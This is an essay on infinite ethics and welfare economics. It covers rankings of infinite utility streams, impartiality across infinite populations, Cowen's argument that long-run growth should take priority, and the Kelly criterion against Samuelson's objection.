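A ranking doesn't have to be based on numerical scores. A dictionary, for example, orders words without scoring them. In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exists.

*Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) gives a half-page version of the proof. It first groups together all the streams that differ only by a finite rearrangement. It then ranks one group above another if some stream in the first is at least as high in every year as some stream in the second. This leaves many pairs of groups unranked, but a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that some complete ranking keeps all these comparisons and ranks the remaining pairs.

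The proof doesn't show how to fill the gaps in the ranking. The second step leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) unranked against each other, because no finite rearrangement of either stream makes it at least as high as the other in every year. Some completed rankings put the first stream higher, and others put the second higher. Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

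Mathematicians have later found ways to locate things that other famous proofs had only shown to exist. Lauwers mentions Brouwer's theorem that certain functions must leave some point where it was. A well-known proof doesn't locate the point, but later methods do. In 2003 Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that nobody would ever find such a method for Svensson's ranking. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2010) proved the conjecture in different ways.

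Lauwers's theorem needs only streams of 0s and 1s, finite anonymity, and a condition that makes a stream better when infinitely many generations gain and none lose. He showed that any complete ranking meeting these conditions can be used to build a "non-Ramsey" collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, which means that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Mathematicians know how to build such a collection only with something like the axiom of choice. Zame's proof leads to a set so irregular that it has no well-defined size. Greinecker and Nielsen explain that the weaker choice axiom, which covers almost everything economists do, isn't enough to prove that these rankings exist.

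Zame also claimed that any such ranking would have to treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this with a ranking that puts one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame had wrongly assumed that if two sets each contain nothing of measurable size, neither does their union. The rest of Zame's results still hold. The correction doesn't help a planner, though, because nobody can find out how this ranking orders streams either. Lauwers thinks Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the debate about how to order streams, which seems right for anyone choosing between two actual policies.

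### How many people have to gain?

Even infinitely many gains can be too few, which raises the question of how many are enough. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, answer this for a condition under which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They also collect earlier results for other conditions. In each row of the table, no generation loses and utility has at least two possible levels.

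| Who must gain before a stream has to count as better | When a function with finite anonymity exists |
|---|---|
| One generation | Never |
| Infinitely many generations | Never |
| A share of generations that approaches 100% | Only with finitely many utility levels |
| All but finitely many generations | Only if the utility levels contain no copy of the integers' order |
| Every generation | Only if the utility levels contain no copy of the integers' order |

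A copy of the integers' order is a set of levels arranged like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with no lowest and no highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3, … contain no such copy, because any selection from them has a lowest member, so this set passes even though it is unbounded. The bounded interval from 0 to 1 fails because it does contain a copy, for example …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. A ceiling on utility doesn't help here, because only the order of the levels matters.

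The endless row of people shows why this order causes trouble. Everyone in it could gain from a mere rearrangement because utilities kept rising in one direction and falling in the other. With levels 1, 2, 3, …, utilities can't keep falling forever, so every stream has a lowest utility. If everyone gains, that lowest utility must rise, so even the simple rule of ranking streams by their lowest utility meets the condition in the table's last row. The rule fails when utilities can take any value from 0 to 1. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is higher than (0, 0, 0, …) in every year, but it has no lowest utility, and ranking by the greatest lower bound instead would tie the two streams at 0.

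Dubey and Laguzzi build their function for the levels 1, 2, 3, … from a ranking of streams. The ranking first compares how many generations each stream has at level 1, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal, it compares the counts at level 2, and so on, stopping if both streams have infinitely many generations at the same level. The function then uses this ranking to compare each stream with an endless list of benchmarks. A stream scores 1/2 for doing at least as well as the first benchmark, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on.

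This function satisfies even strong anonymity, but few people who care about totals would want it. It ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1000, 1000, …), because the second stream has one generation at level 1. It also treats (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1000, 1, 1000, …) as equally good, because both have infinitely many generations at level 1, even though every other generation is 999 units better off in the second stream.

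If the levels do contain a copy of the integers' order, every complete ranking that meets the "all but finitely many" condition and finite anonymity is impossible to construct, in the same sense as Svensson's. This holds even if the ranking doesn't have to be expressed as a number.

A month later, in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, the same two economists, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), replaced anonymity with a principle that favours the worse-off. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if one generation gains, a better-off one loses, and the first is still the worse-off of the two afterwards. For levels such as 1, 2, 3, … they give an explicit, complete ranking that satisfies both this principle and strong Pareto. It compares two streams by finding the first year in which only one of them is at the lowest level. The ranking is complete and sensitive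 but not impartial, because it puts (2, 1, 2, 2, …) above (1, 2, 2, 2, …), although the two differ only by a swap between the first two years.

### People in no particular order

Running totals add up utility in order, year by year, but infinitely many people scattered through space have no natural order. One option is to pick a point, draw a sphere around it, add up the utility inside and let the sphere grow so that it eventually includes each person. If utility has the same density ρ everywhere, Ord's method gives a total of (4/3)πρω³, where ω is the infinite number he uses as the radius.

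The total can depend on the point from which we start counting. Imagine houses along an endless road, numbered by the integers. Everyone to the right of house 0 has a utility of 1, everyone to the left has −1, and house 0 itself has 0. If we start at house 0 and expand equally in both directions, the total is always 0. If we start at house 10, it settles at 20, and if we start at house −10, it settles at −20. So this world is better than, worse than or as good as an empty one, depending on where we start. Ord accepts that his method needs a privileged origin, that physical space is widely thought not to have one, and that relativity adds further complications.

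Adding up by place or date can also conflict with what is good for people. Imagine infinitely many immortal people who all start out happy, and a sphere of misery that permanently engulfs a few more of them every day. On any date, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks wonderful when judged day by day. But each person is happy for only a finite time and then miserable for ever, which makes the world terrible for everyone in it.

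Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that people should take precedence over places and dates in such conflicts. If two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for some and worse for none, then the first is better overall, wherever and whenever those people live. This seems right to me only if well-being matters because of the people who have it, which most utilitarians believe.

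Impartiality also needs a new definition, since strong anonymity has already failed and finite anonymity still allows rankings that depend on an order. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) uses permutation invariance, which requires that if one world is at least as good as another, this stays true when the same rearrangement is applied to both. The condition doesn't require a world to be exactly as good as its rearrangements.

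Strong Pareto passes this test because a gain for someone is still a gain after both worlds have been rearranged. Overtaking fails it, as two streams show. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) above (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …), since the first stream's running total grows twice as fast. But each stream has infinitely many 1s, so a single rearrangement can turn each into the other, which reverses the ranking.

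Permutation invariance and strong Pareto together rule out completeness, by an argument that Goodman and Lederman credit to Askell. Suppose infinitely many people live in the north and infinitely many in the south, all at 0. A planner can raise either all the northerners or all the southerners to 1.

If helping the north were better, then swapping northerners with southerners in both worlds would make helping the south better, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, helping the south can't be better. Suppose the two are equally good. Helping every northerner except one, say Nora, is worse than helping them all, so it must also be worse than helping the south. But the northerners without Nora are still infinite in number, and we can swap them with the southerners. After that swap, helping the south would be worse than helping the north without Nora, which is another contradiction. So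 the two options are incomparable, because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Askell extends this kind of argument to worlds that contain partly or entirely different people, and concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable.

A cleverer rule might still rank some of these pairs, and Goodman and Lederman show which comparisons it could make. Their ranking adds up each person's difference in utility between two worlds. If the sum is the same in every order, it determines the ranking, and an infinite gain counts as better. If the sum depends on the order, the worlds are incomparable. When each world contains only finitely many different levels of utility, no ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and one further condition can make any comparisons beyond these. The further condition is that averaging two worlds with the same third world, in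 the same proportions, never overturns a ranking between them.

The result is less decisive than a utilitarian would hope. If three people lose and infinitely many gain a unit each, the change is an improvement. But if there are infinitely many northerners and infinitely many southerners, giving a million units to each northerner is incomparable with giving one unit to each southerner. We can match two million southerners to each northerner as easily as one, so there is no fact about which group's gains add up to more.

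The result depends partly on the averaging condition. Without that condition, Goodman and Lederman found a ranking that puts giving two units to each member of one infinite group above giving one unit to each member of another. They also found a more decisive ranking for worlds with infinitely many levels of utility. It puts a gain of one unit each for infinitely many people above gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for infinitely many others.

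### Choosing what to give up

Nick Bostrom has worried that in an infinite world nothing anyone does would matter. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, saving a life changes an infinite total by a finite amount, which in standard arithmetic is no change. A utilitarian would then have no reason to save anyone, a problem Bostrom called "infinitarian paralysis".

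Comparing worlds person by person removes the simplest form of the problem. If two worlds differ only in that one person is better off in one of them, strong Pareto ranks that world higher, and no total is needed. But few real acts have such limited effects. If the future is endless, a policy that changes who meets whom may eventually help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others. Under Goodman and Lederman's ranking, its outcome is then incomparable with the alternative, so the planner again can't use the ranking to choose between them.

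Asheim and colleagues also point out that climate policy affects which people are born, so there may be no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another and compare them person by person. They therefore keep strong anonymity and weaken strong Pareto instead. They add four conditions that they consider fairly innocuous, including continuity and a very weak preference for transfers to the worse-off. One person's gain can then count only if all but finitely many other people are better off than that person by more than some fixed amount.

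If one person is at 3 and infinitely many are at 10, raising the one to 4 is an improvement, but raising someone from 10 to 1,000 isn't. Adding new people never makes the world better, however good their lives are. Asheim and colleagues compare this to David Hilbert's imaginary hotel, which has infinitely many rooms and can always fit in another guest, except that in their theory the guests are "invariably unwelcome". A planner who wanted the largest total could hardly accept a theory in which almost nothing adds to it.

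Giving up impartiality preserves more of the original goal. A planner can discount future welfare, or treat the order of the years as morally important and use the overtaking criterion, which still leaves some outcomes unranked against each other. Neither approach helps much with people scattered through space, unless the planner also picks a place to start.

Askell argues that giving up completeness creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible. It looks like the smallest sacrifice, since it withholds some verdicts and adds no objectionable ones, but an agent still has to act when the options are incomparable. Suppose an agent may always switch to an option that isn't worse. Starting from a plan to help all the northerners, the agent may switch to helping the southerners, and then to helping all the northerners except Nora. After these two switches, Nora has lost her unit and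 nobody has gained anything, whereas Eve needed infinitely many choices to reach a bad outcome.

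## Does the faster-growing option always win?

A society can often choose between living well now and growing faster. Suppose that consumption on path A starts at 1 and grows 2% a year for ever, while consumption on path B starts at 0.5 and grows 2.1% a year, both compounded continuously. Nothing is uncertain, the population never changes and the years have a natural order, so a planner can compare the paths by their running totals. B eventually provides more consumption than A every year, because a permanently higher growth rate overcomes any finite gap in starting level. Whether B also provides more total utility depends on how utility rises with consumption, and on some assumptions its total never catches up with A's.

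### A head start against a faster rate

After t years, consumption is e^(0.02t) on path A and 0.5 × e^(0.021t) on path B. B's consumption divided by A's is therefore 0.5 × e^(0.001t), so B catches up when e^(0.001t) reaches 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so this takes about 693 years. By then A's consumption has doubled 20 times, and people on both paths consume about a million times what people on A consumed at the start.

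If utility equals consumption, the running totals after T years are

A: 50 × (e^(0.02T) − 1)

B: 23.8 × (e^(0.021T) − 1),

where 50 is 1/0.02 and 23.8 is 0.5/0.021. After several centuries the −1s hardly matter, so B takes the lead when e^(0.001T) reaches 50/23.8, or 2.1. That happens after about 742 years, only 49 years after B's yearly level passes A's. Seven centuries of losses disappear so quickly because they are tiny compared with what comes later. At 2% growth, the most recent 50 years always account for about 63% of everything that people have consumed since the start.

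With log utility, A provides 0.02t units of utility in year t and B provides 0.021t − 0.693. B starts 0.693 behind and gains 0.001 a year on A, so its yearly utility matches A's after 693 years. B's yearly lead then grows at the same rate, and it takes another 693 years to make up the accumulated deficit. B's running total therefore passes A's after 1,386 years.

If utility is 1 − 1/c, each year's utility falls short of the ceiling of 1 by 1/c, which is e^(−0.02t) on A and 2 × e^(−0.021t) on B. Over all time these shortfalls add up to 1/0.02, or 50, for A, and 2/0.021, or about 95, for B. A is therefore better by about 45 units, even though B grows faster for ever and is ahead in every year after year 693. From that year on, B can gain at most 0.00005 on A in total, because that is the sum of A's remaining shortfalls.

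| η | Utility | When B's running total passes A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | after 742 years |
| 0.5 | 2√c | after 791 years |
| 1 | log c | after 1,386 years |
| 2 | −1/c, or 1 − 1/c | never |

The general condition for power utility has two parts. If η is 1 or less and both paths grow, the faster one always wins without discounting, however small its lead in growth and however poor its start. If η is greater than 1, the total shortfall is proportional to c0^(1−η)/g, where c0 is starting consumption and g is the growth rate. B then wins only if

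gB/gA > (cA/cB)^(η−1),

where cA and cB are the starting levels. At η = 2, a path that starts at half of A's level has to grow more than twice as fast, so B would need over 4% a year. At 2.1%, B wins only if η is below about 1.07. Smaller sacrifices are much easier to justify. A path that starts at 0.9 needs growth of only 2.22% to beat A at η = 2.

A path that stagnates can still lose when utility has a ceiling. Chakravarty noted that with this kind of utility, constant consumption leaves an infinite total shortfall. Suppose A's people had a million units each from the start but never got richer. They would fall short of the ceiling by a millionth of a unit every year, and after about 95 million years their accumulated shortfall would exceed B's.

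### The comparison with discounting

With linear utility and a discount rate δ, a path that starts at c and grows at g has a total of c/(δ − g) if δ is greater than g. A is therefore worth 1/(δ − 0.02) and B is worth 0.5/(δ − 0.021). At a discount rate of 3%, A is worth 100 and B about 56. At 2.15%, A is worth 667 and B 1,000. They tie at 2.2%, where both are worth 500.

B wins at any discount rate below 2.2%. At rates above 2% and up to 2.1%, B's total is infinite and A's is finite. At 2% or less both totals are infinite, so the planner has to go back to comparing running totals, and B's is eventually larger. Chakravarty warned against simply assuming a discount rate high enough to keep the total finite. Nobody knows the future growth rate, so making that assumption settles much of the question in advance.

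With log utility, B wins only if the planner is far more patient. The discounted total is log(c)/δ + g/δ², so δ must be below 0.001/0.693, or about 0.14% a year, which is 1 divided by the 693 years B takes to catch up. Ramsey considered a rate of 0.75%, which would favour A. With utility 1 − 1/c, the discounted shortfalls are 1/(δ + 0.02) for A and 2/(δ + 0.021) for B, so A wins at every discount rate. Two planners who both discount at 1% can therefore disagree about A and B if one values consumption in proportion to its amount and the other by its logarithm.

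### When the growth rate is the goal

Some objectives skip utility and aim at growth directly. The long-run growth rate of consumption is the limit of

(1/t) × log c(t)

as t increases. For A this is always 2%. For B it is 2.1% minus 0.693/t, which gives 1.4% after a century, 2.03% after a thousand years and 2.1% in the limit. A planner who maximises this number must choose B, even if people's utility is 1 − 1/c and B leaves them worse off in total.

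Any fixed advantage in the level of consumption disappears in the same way. Multiplying consumption on A by a trillion adds 27.6 to its logarithm in every year. Divided by t, this is 2.8 percentage points after a thousand years, 0.003 points after a million years and zero in the limit. So A ties with a version of itself that is a trillion times richer in every year. It also ties with a version in which people live at subsistence for a billion years before growth begins.

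The planner could use the starting level to break ties between paths that grow equally fast, but would still prefer a path that grew one ten-thousandth of a percentage point faster to one that started a trillion times richer. The faster path would take about 28 million years to catch up.

A planner who cares only about long-run growth rates ignores some advantages that grow without limit. If consumption rises by one unit a year for ever, its logarithm rises more and more slowly, so its long-run growth rate is zero. The planner is therefore indifferent between this and permanent poverty, which also has a growth rate of zero.

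The formula is an average of yearly growth rates, so it has the same fault as the long-run average of utility that Nakamura defends.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) gives an investor's reason for wanting such an objective. If investors wait long enough, they can be as certain as they like that the option with the highest long-run growth rate will have outgrown every other option. This result is mainly interesting when returns are random. When returns are certain, it shows only that B eventually passes A, and the 693-year wait has no effect on the objective.

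The paper also requires a long-run growth rate to exist, which isn't guaranteed. If booms and slumps keep getting longer, average growth can swing up and down for ever, like the utility streams that have no average.

### Cowen's case for growth

The best-known practical argument for putting growth first is in the economist Tyler Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen wants societies to maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting absolute human rights. He summarised the argument in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a symposium on the book.

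Cowen starts from the problem that almost every policy helps some people and harms others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. But nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society, as a comparison of Denmark today with Denmark in 1930 suggests. If that judgement is sound, it supports a higher rate of growth sustained over a long time, which is how a society becomes much richer.

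Cowen's argument for growth relies mostly on compounding. He calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. Two extra percentage points a year triple income in 55.5 years. In a 2018 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, he compared a well-run economy to the "Crusonia plant", the economist Frank Knight's imaginary crop that keeps growing for ever.

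The argument also needs a discount rate on well-being at or near zero, though Cowen accepts discounting for sums of money. At 5% a year, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years, according to the Cato Institute's review of Cowen's book, *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return centuries later having aged only a little. It would be absurd, he argues, to care less about their welfare because their ship was fast.

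Cowen thinks rights limit what a government may do to increase growth. He wouldn't allow anyone to torture and kill innocent babies even if it raised growth permanently, though he says little about which other rights people have. He also defines wealth more broadly than GDP, to include leisure and a healthy environment, and he counts only growth that can last.

His examples involve much bigger differences in growth than the 0.1 percentage points between A and B. If B grew at 3%, its level would pass A's after 69 years, and its running total of log utility would pass A's after 139. But if utility were 1 − 1/c, B's total shortfall would be 67 against A's 50, so an extra percentage point of growth for ever still wouldn't be worth halving consumption today.

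Cowen thinks people should work hard, save, look after their families and invest in good institutions, but he doesn't ask anyone to halve their consumption. The philosopher Agnes Callard found it odd that such a radical premise about the future should support roughly the way Americans already live. Cowen replied in the same symposium that he would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, and that most people should give away at least a tenth of their income. He added that people's duty to save is weaker while returns on extra investment remain low. Without this qualification, maximising an undiscounted total can require enormous saving, as Ramsey found.

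Joshua Kim, another contributor, asked why, if our grandchildren will be much richer than us anyway, the poor today should give up anything to make them richer still. Compounding makes this problem worse, since at growth rates of just under 2%, American income per head would rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050. Cowen replied that good spending on things like education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposes. This may often be true, but it doesn't help with the cases where helping the poor today and raising growth do conflict.

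### Do policies change the rate or the level?

Critics most often attack the premise that governments can choose a path like B at all. In Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2019), the economist Noah Smith points out that in standard models a tax cut raises output a little, and then growth continues at its old rate. Cutting the top tax rate from 40% to 25% is unlikely to make people hundreds of times richer in a few centuries. The economist Scott Sumner guesses in Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* that about 99% of growth policies work this way. They bring a country closer to what existing science and technology allow, and then the effect levels off.

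On path A, a reform that permanently raises consumption by 5% but leaves growth at 2% brings every later level of consumption forward by about two and a half years. An undiscounted total counts all of this permanent benefit, but the lead in years doesn't grow.

Smith allows one big exception for models that follow the economist Paul Romer, in which higher output pays for more research, which produces more ideas and so raises output again. In these models, anything that raises GDP today has enormous effects later. But Smith doubts that the Industrial Revolution started in Britain and the Netherlands because GDP was slightly higher there. He notes that even with centuries of hindsight, it isn't obvious what an official in Ming China should have done to industrialise the country.

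The growth economist Charles Jones's model in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* supports the critics on the long run. In the model, income per person depends on the number of researchers, because any number of people can use an idea at once. For income per person to keep growing at a steady rate, the number of researchers has to keep growing too. A country can train more of its people or move more of them into research, but neither can go on for ever, because the share of the population working as researchers can't exceed 100%. In the end, growth in income per person depends on growth in population.

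In the same model, a level effect can look like faster growth for decades. US income per person has grown about 2% a year in recent decades, and population growth explains only 0.3 percentage points of that. Jones, quoted in Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper*, attributes more than 80% of recent growth to other factors, chiefly rising education, better use of talent and resources, and a larger share of people doing research. These are all level effects, but they have kept growth above its long-run rate for over 50 years.

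A planner who chose B on evidence like this could be badly disappointed. If B's extra tenth of a point of growth ended after 50 years, B's consumption would stay at about 53% of A's for ever.

AI could change this part of the argument. Jones considers the possibility that it will augment or even replace human researchers, in which case the supply of researchers would no longer depend on births. But Cowen explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 why he thought AI wouldn't drive explosive growth.

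Level effects can still be huge. Sumner imagines reforms that lift North Korea from 10% to 60% of the world's economic potential, the level he estimates for South Korea. That sixfold gain would raise output as much as 90 years of growth at 2%. Cowen's favourite example, South Korea's rise since the early 1960s, looks largely like a gain of this kind. The gain is no less valuable for that, but the rate of growth is a poor guide to what was good about it.

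A third possibility lies between a change of level and a change of rate. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes an "advancement", which brings all later progress forward by a fixed time, from a "speed-up", which makes all of it happen faster. Suppose path A lasts exactly 1,000 years and utility is log c. A one-year advancement adds about 20 units to the total, while a 1% speed-up, which raises growth from 2% to 2.02%, adds about 100. These figures assume a fixed end date. If progress brings the end closer, for example by leading to a fatal technology sooner, the advancement adds nothing and the speed-up loses about 99 units, because people pass through the same stages but spend less time at each.

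Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are advancements, because someone else would have made the same breakthrough later. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably changed only when it began. He also doubts that an advancement can be as valuable as preventing extinction. If humanity could last a million years, mostly at a high plateau, reaching that plateau a year earlier would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers.

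Cowen replied to similar worries from Wiblin, his interviewer, that growth and stability usually go together, since poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to cope with droughts. He also admitted that economists know much more about what damages growth than about what raises it. If one policy has a 2% chance of being the best and every alternative has a 1% chance, he would back the first, but not dogmatically. That's a sensible way to choose a policy, but it gives little reason to accept a large, certain sacrifice today.

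### Does welfare keep rising with income?

Even a permanent rise in growth is valuable only to the extent that it improves welfare. Cowen cites surveys showing that richer people are much happier than poorer people in the same country. The differences between countries are less clear, which he attributes partly to language. Kenyans, for example, report being fairly happy with their health care because they are used to a lower standard. He adds that surveys leave out everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer society would have had.

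Sumner is unconvinced, because he thinks people get used to what they have. In his view, a fuzzy black-and-white television gave as much pleasure in 1960 as a far better one does now. He wouldn't be surprised if, once people had the necessities, doubling income per person raised utility by only 1% or 2%. He also complains that Cowen sometimes treats not discounting future utility as if it meant not discounting future consumption, though the two differ when future people are rich. Sumner says he would have got more from an extra $100 when he was young than from an extra $2,000 today.

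Even if Sumner's guess is right, B still wins after 1,386 years. If every doubling of income adds 1% of today's utility, utility still rises with the logarithm of income, and multiplying all utilities by a small constant doesn't change the ranking of A and B. But growth becomes less valuable compared with everything else. A thousand years of 2% growth would make people 485 million times richer but only 29% to 58% better off, and some other change, such as a cure for depression, might do as much good much sooner. Sumner still supports growth on most policy questions, because he thinks even a 20% chance that wealth makes people happier is worth pursuing.

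Without discounting, A can beat B only if utility has a ceiling, and Cowen comes close to accepting one. He told Wiblin that human life could perhaps become twice as good and quite a bit longer, but probably not a hundred or a thousand times better. He also grants that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. His stronger reasons come from other values, such as creativity, discovery and tolerance. But if those values also level off as people get richer, A can still beat B, because the arithmetic is the same whatever utility consists of.

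Surveys are unlikely to settle the matter. Without discounting, the ranking of A and B changes at η = 1.07, well inside the range that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 can't show whether welfare has an upper limit, because the scale itself stops at 10.

In Cowen's view, the total can also grow by adding people. He expects that once people have learned to make life about as good as it can be, the aim will be to have more people living it. The case for growth would then no longer depend on anyone getting richer.

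He concedes that the argument for maximising growth fails if civilisation is likely to collapse soon, and he regards this as the main threat to his view. He thinks the chance of lasting progress is enough to support the argument, and his best guess is that around ten billion people will live on Earth for centuries, though not for 50,000 years. If the future lasts 1,000 years, B beats A with linear utility but loses with log utility. A path that started as poor as B but grew at 3% would beat A in both cases.

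## With random returns, should one maximise growth or expected wealth?

Paths A and B grew at fixed rates, so the faster one was sure to get ahead eventually. When returns are random, one option can have the higher expected wealth while another is almost certain to be ahead after enough time. In the standard example, the bettor with the highest expected wealth is nearly certain to lose everything.

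### A coin that wins 60% of the time

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction f of their wealth on a coin that wins 60% of the time and pays even odds. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, explain how to find the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. Over many bets the share of wins settles at 60%, so the logarithm of wealth rises on average by

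g(f) = 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest where its slope, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero, which happens at f = 0.2. At even odds, the best stake is always the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, after J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956.

At a stake of 20%, the growth rate is 0.020 per bet. The median Kelly bettor wins 60 of the first 100 bets and ends up with 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or 7.5 times their starting wealth. But each bet raises expected wealth by 4%, so the mean after 100 bets is 1.04^100, or about 50 times the starting wealth. More than half of that mean comes from the luckiest 4% of bettors, who win at least 69 times. About 18% of bettors end up with less than they started with.

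Someone who wants the highest expected wealth should instead stake everything every time, because each pound staked becomes £1.20 on average. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* credits Kelly with the insight that this is true for any number of bets, although the first loss then ruins the bettor. After 100 bets, this bettor's mean wealth is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times the starting amount, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 in 10^23.

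Both facts hold because the lone survivor would be so rich. A hundred doublings multiply wealth by about 1.27 × 10^30, and multiplying that by the tiny probability gives 83 million. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* compares this to diffusion. Larger stakes spread the possible outcomes so widely that a few extreme ones raise the mean, even as the typical outcome gets worse.

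The all-in bettor has a 60% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor after one bet, but only a 0.6% chance after ten.

### What Breiman proved

Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), made precise the claim that the Kelly bettor wins in the long run. He compared the Kelly bettor with a rival who faces the same outcomes over repeated, independent bets, each with finitely many possible outcomes.

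- Whatever the rival does, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's almost surely approaches a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1.
- If the rival never risks everything, the Kelly bettor's wealth divided by the rival's almost surely grows without limit whenever the rival's shortfalls in expected growth add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite amount, the ratio stays finite.
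- As a target gets larger without limit, the Kelly bettor's expected number of bets to reach it becomes at most equal to any rival's. This needs a technical condition, which the 60% coin meets.

A rival who always stakes 10%, for example, gives up about 0.005 of growth on every bet. Those shortfalls add up without limit, so the Kelly bettor eventually becomes a million times richer than the rival, then a billion times richer, and so on. If the rival instead switches to 20% after the first 100 bets, the total shortfall stops at about 0.51, and the rival reaches a very distant target about 25 bets later on average than the Kelly bettor.

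These results hold in the limit, and they can take many bets to show. The Kelly bettor has about a 70% chance of being ahead of the bettor who always stakes 10% after 100 bets, and a 94% chance after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the wait can be especially long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation.

The Kelly rule doesn't maximise the chance of reaching a fixed target by a fixed deadline. For example, a bettor who has half the target and one bet left should stake everything. But Breiman proved that, for coin tossing, the difference between the Kelly bettor's chance of success and the best possible chance shrinks to zero as the number of bets grows.

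### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor would almost certainly end up ahead, but denied that this made the Kelly rule best for everyone. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he argued that the rule is the wrong choice for anyone with power utility other than the logarithm, however many bets there are. He repeated the point in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), written almost entirely in words of one syllable, while granting that the Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars". A high chance of finishing ahead doesn't show how much the bettor stands to lose in the remaining cases.

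In letters to William Ziemba, a defender of the Kelly rule, Samuelson described three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm of his, and Harriet's is −1/wealth. Ziemba added Victor, whose utility is simply his wealth, and named him after a hedge fund trader known for huge returns and disasters. On the 60% coin, the best stake f satisfies (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η) when η is above zero.

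| Investor | η | Best stake | Growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Mean wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | 2 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Dick | 1 | 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 38.5% | 0.001 | 1.1 | about 1,650 |
| Victor | 0 | 100% | no growth, ruin at the first loss | 0 | about 83 million |

Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to stake 20%. She wants the expected value of 1/wealth to be as low as possible, and each Kelly bet multiplies it by

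0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

The Kelly rule is therefore worth exactly as much to her as not betting, whether she makes one bet or a million. At her own stake of 10.1%, 100 bets are worth as much to her as a certain 2.76-fold gain, and 1,000 bets as much as a certain gain of about 25,700-fold. The more bets she makes, the worse Dick's advice is for her compared with her own stake, even though the chance that it leaves her richer also rises towards 1.

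*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes the dispute in much the same way. Nobody doubts that the Kelly rule maximises expected log wealth. Samuelson objected to recommending it to every investor, and he seems to be right about that.

### Ziemba's reply

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts Samuelson's theoretical objections to Kelly betting but defends its use in practice. He also gives an example that supports Samuelson. In a simulation, investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the money staked. Of 1,000 Kelly bettors, 870 finished ahead and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest ended up with $18.

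Ziemba's usual remedy is to mix the Kelly stake with cash. Bettors who staked half the Kelly amount had a 99% chance of keeping at least half of their money, compared with 92% for full Kelly bettors, but only one in a thousand made a hundredfold gain. Harriet's best stake is close to half Kelly, so this advice is closer to Samuelson's position than full Kelly betting is.

Another practical reason to bet less is that the bettor may misjudge the odds. If the coin wins only 55% of the time, a bettor who believes it wins 60% and stakes 20% of their wealth has a growth rate just below zero. Ziemba and MacLean warn that the Kelly rule is very sensitive to such errors. They describe an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but the investor put in 10%.

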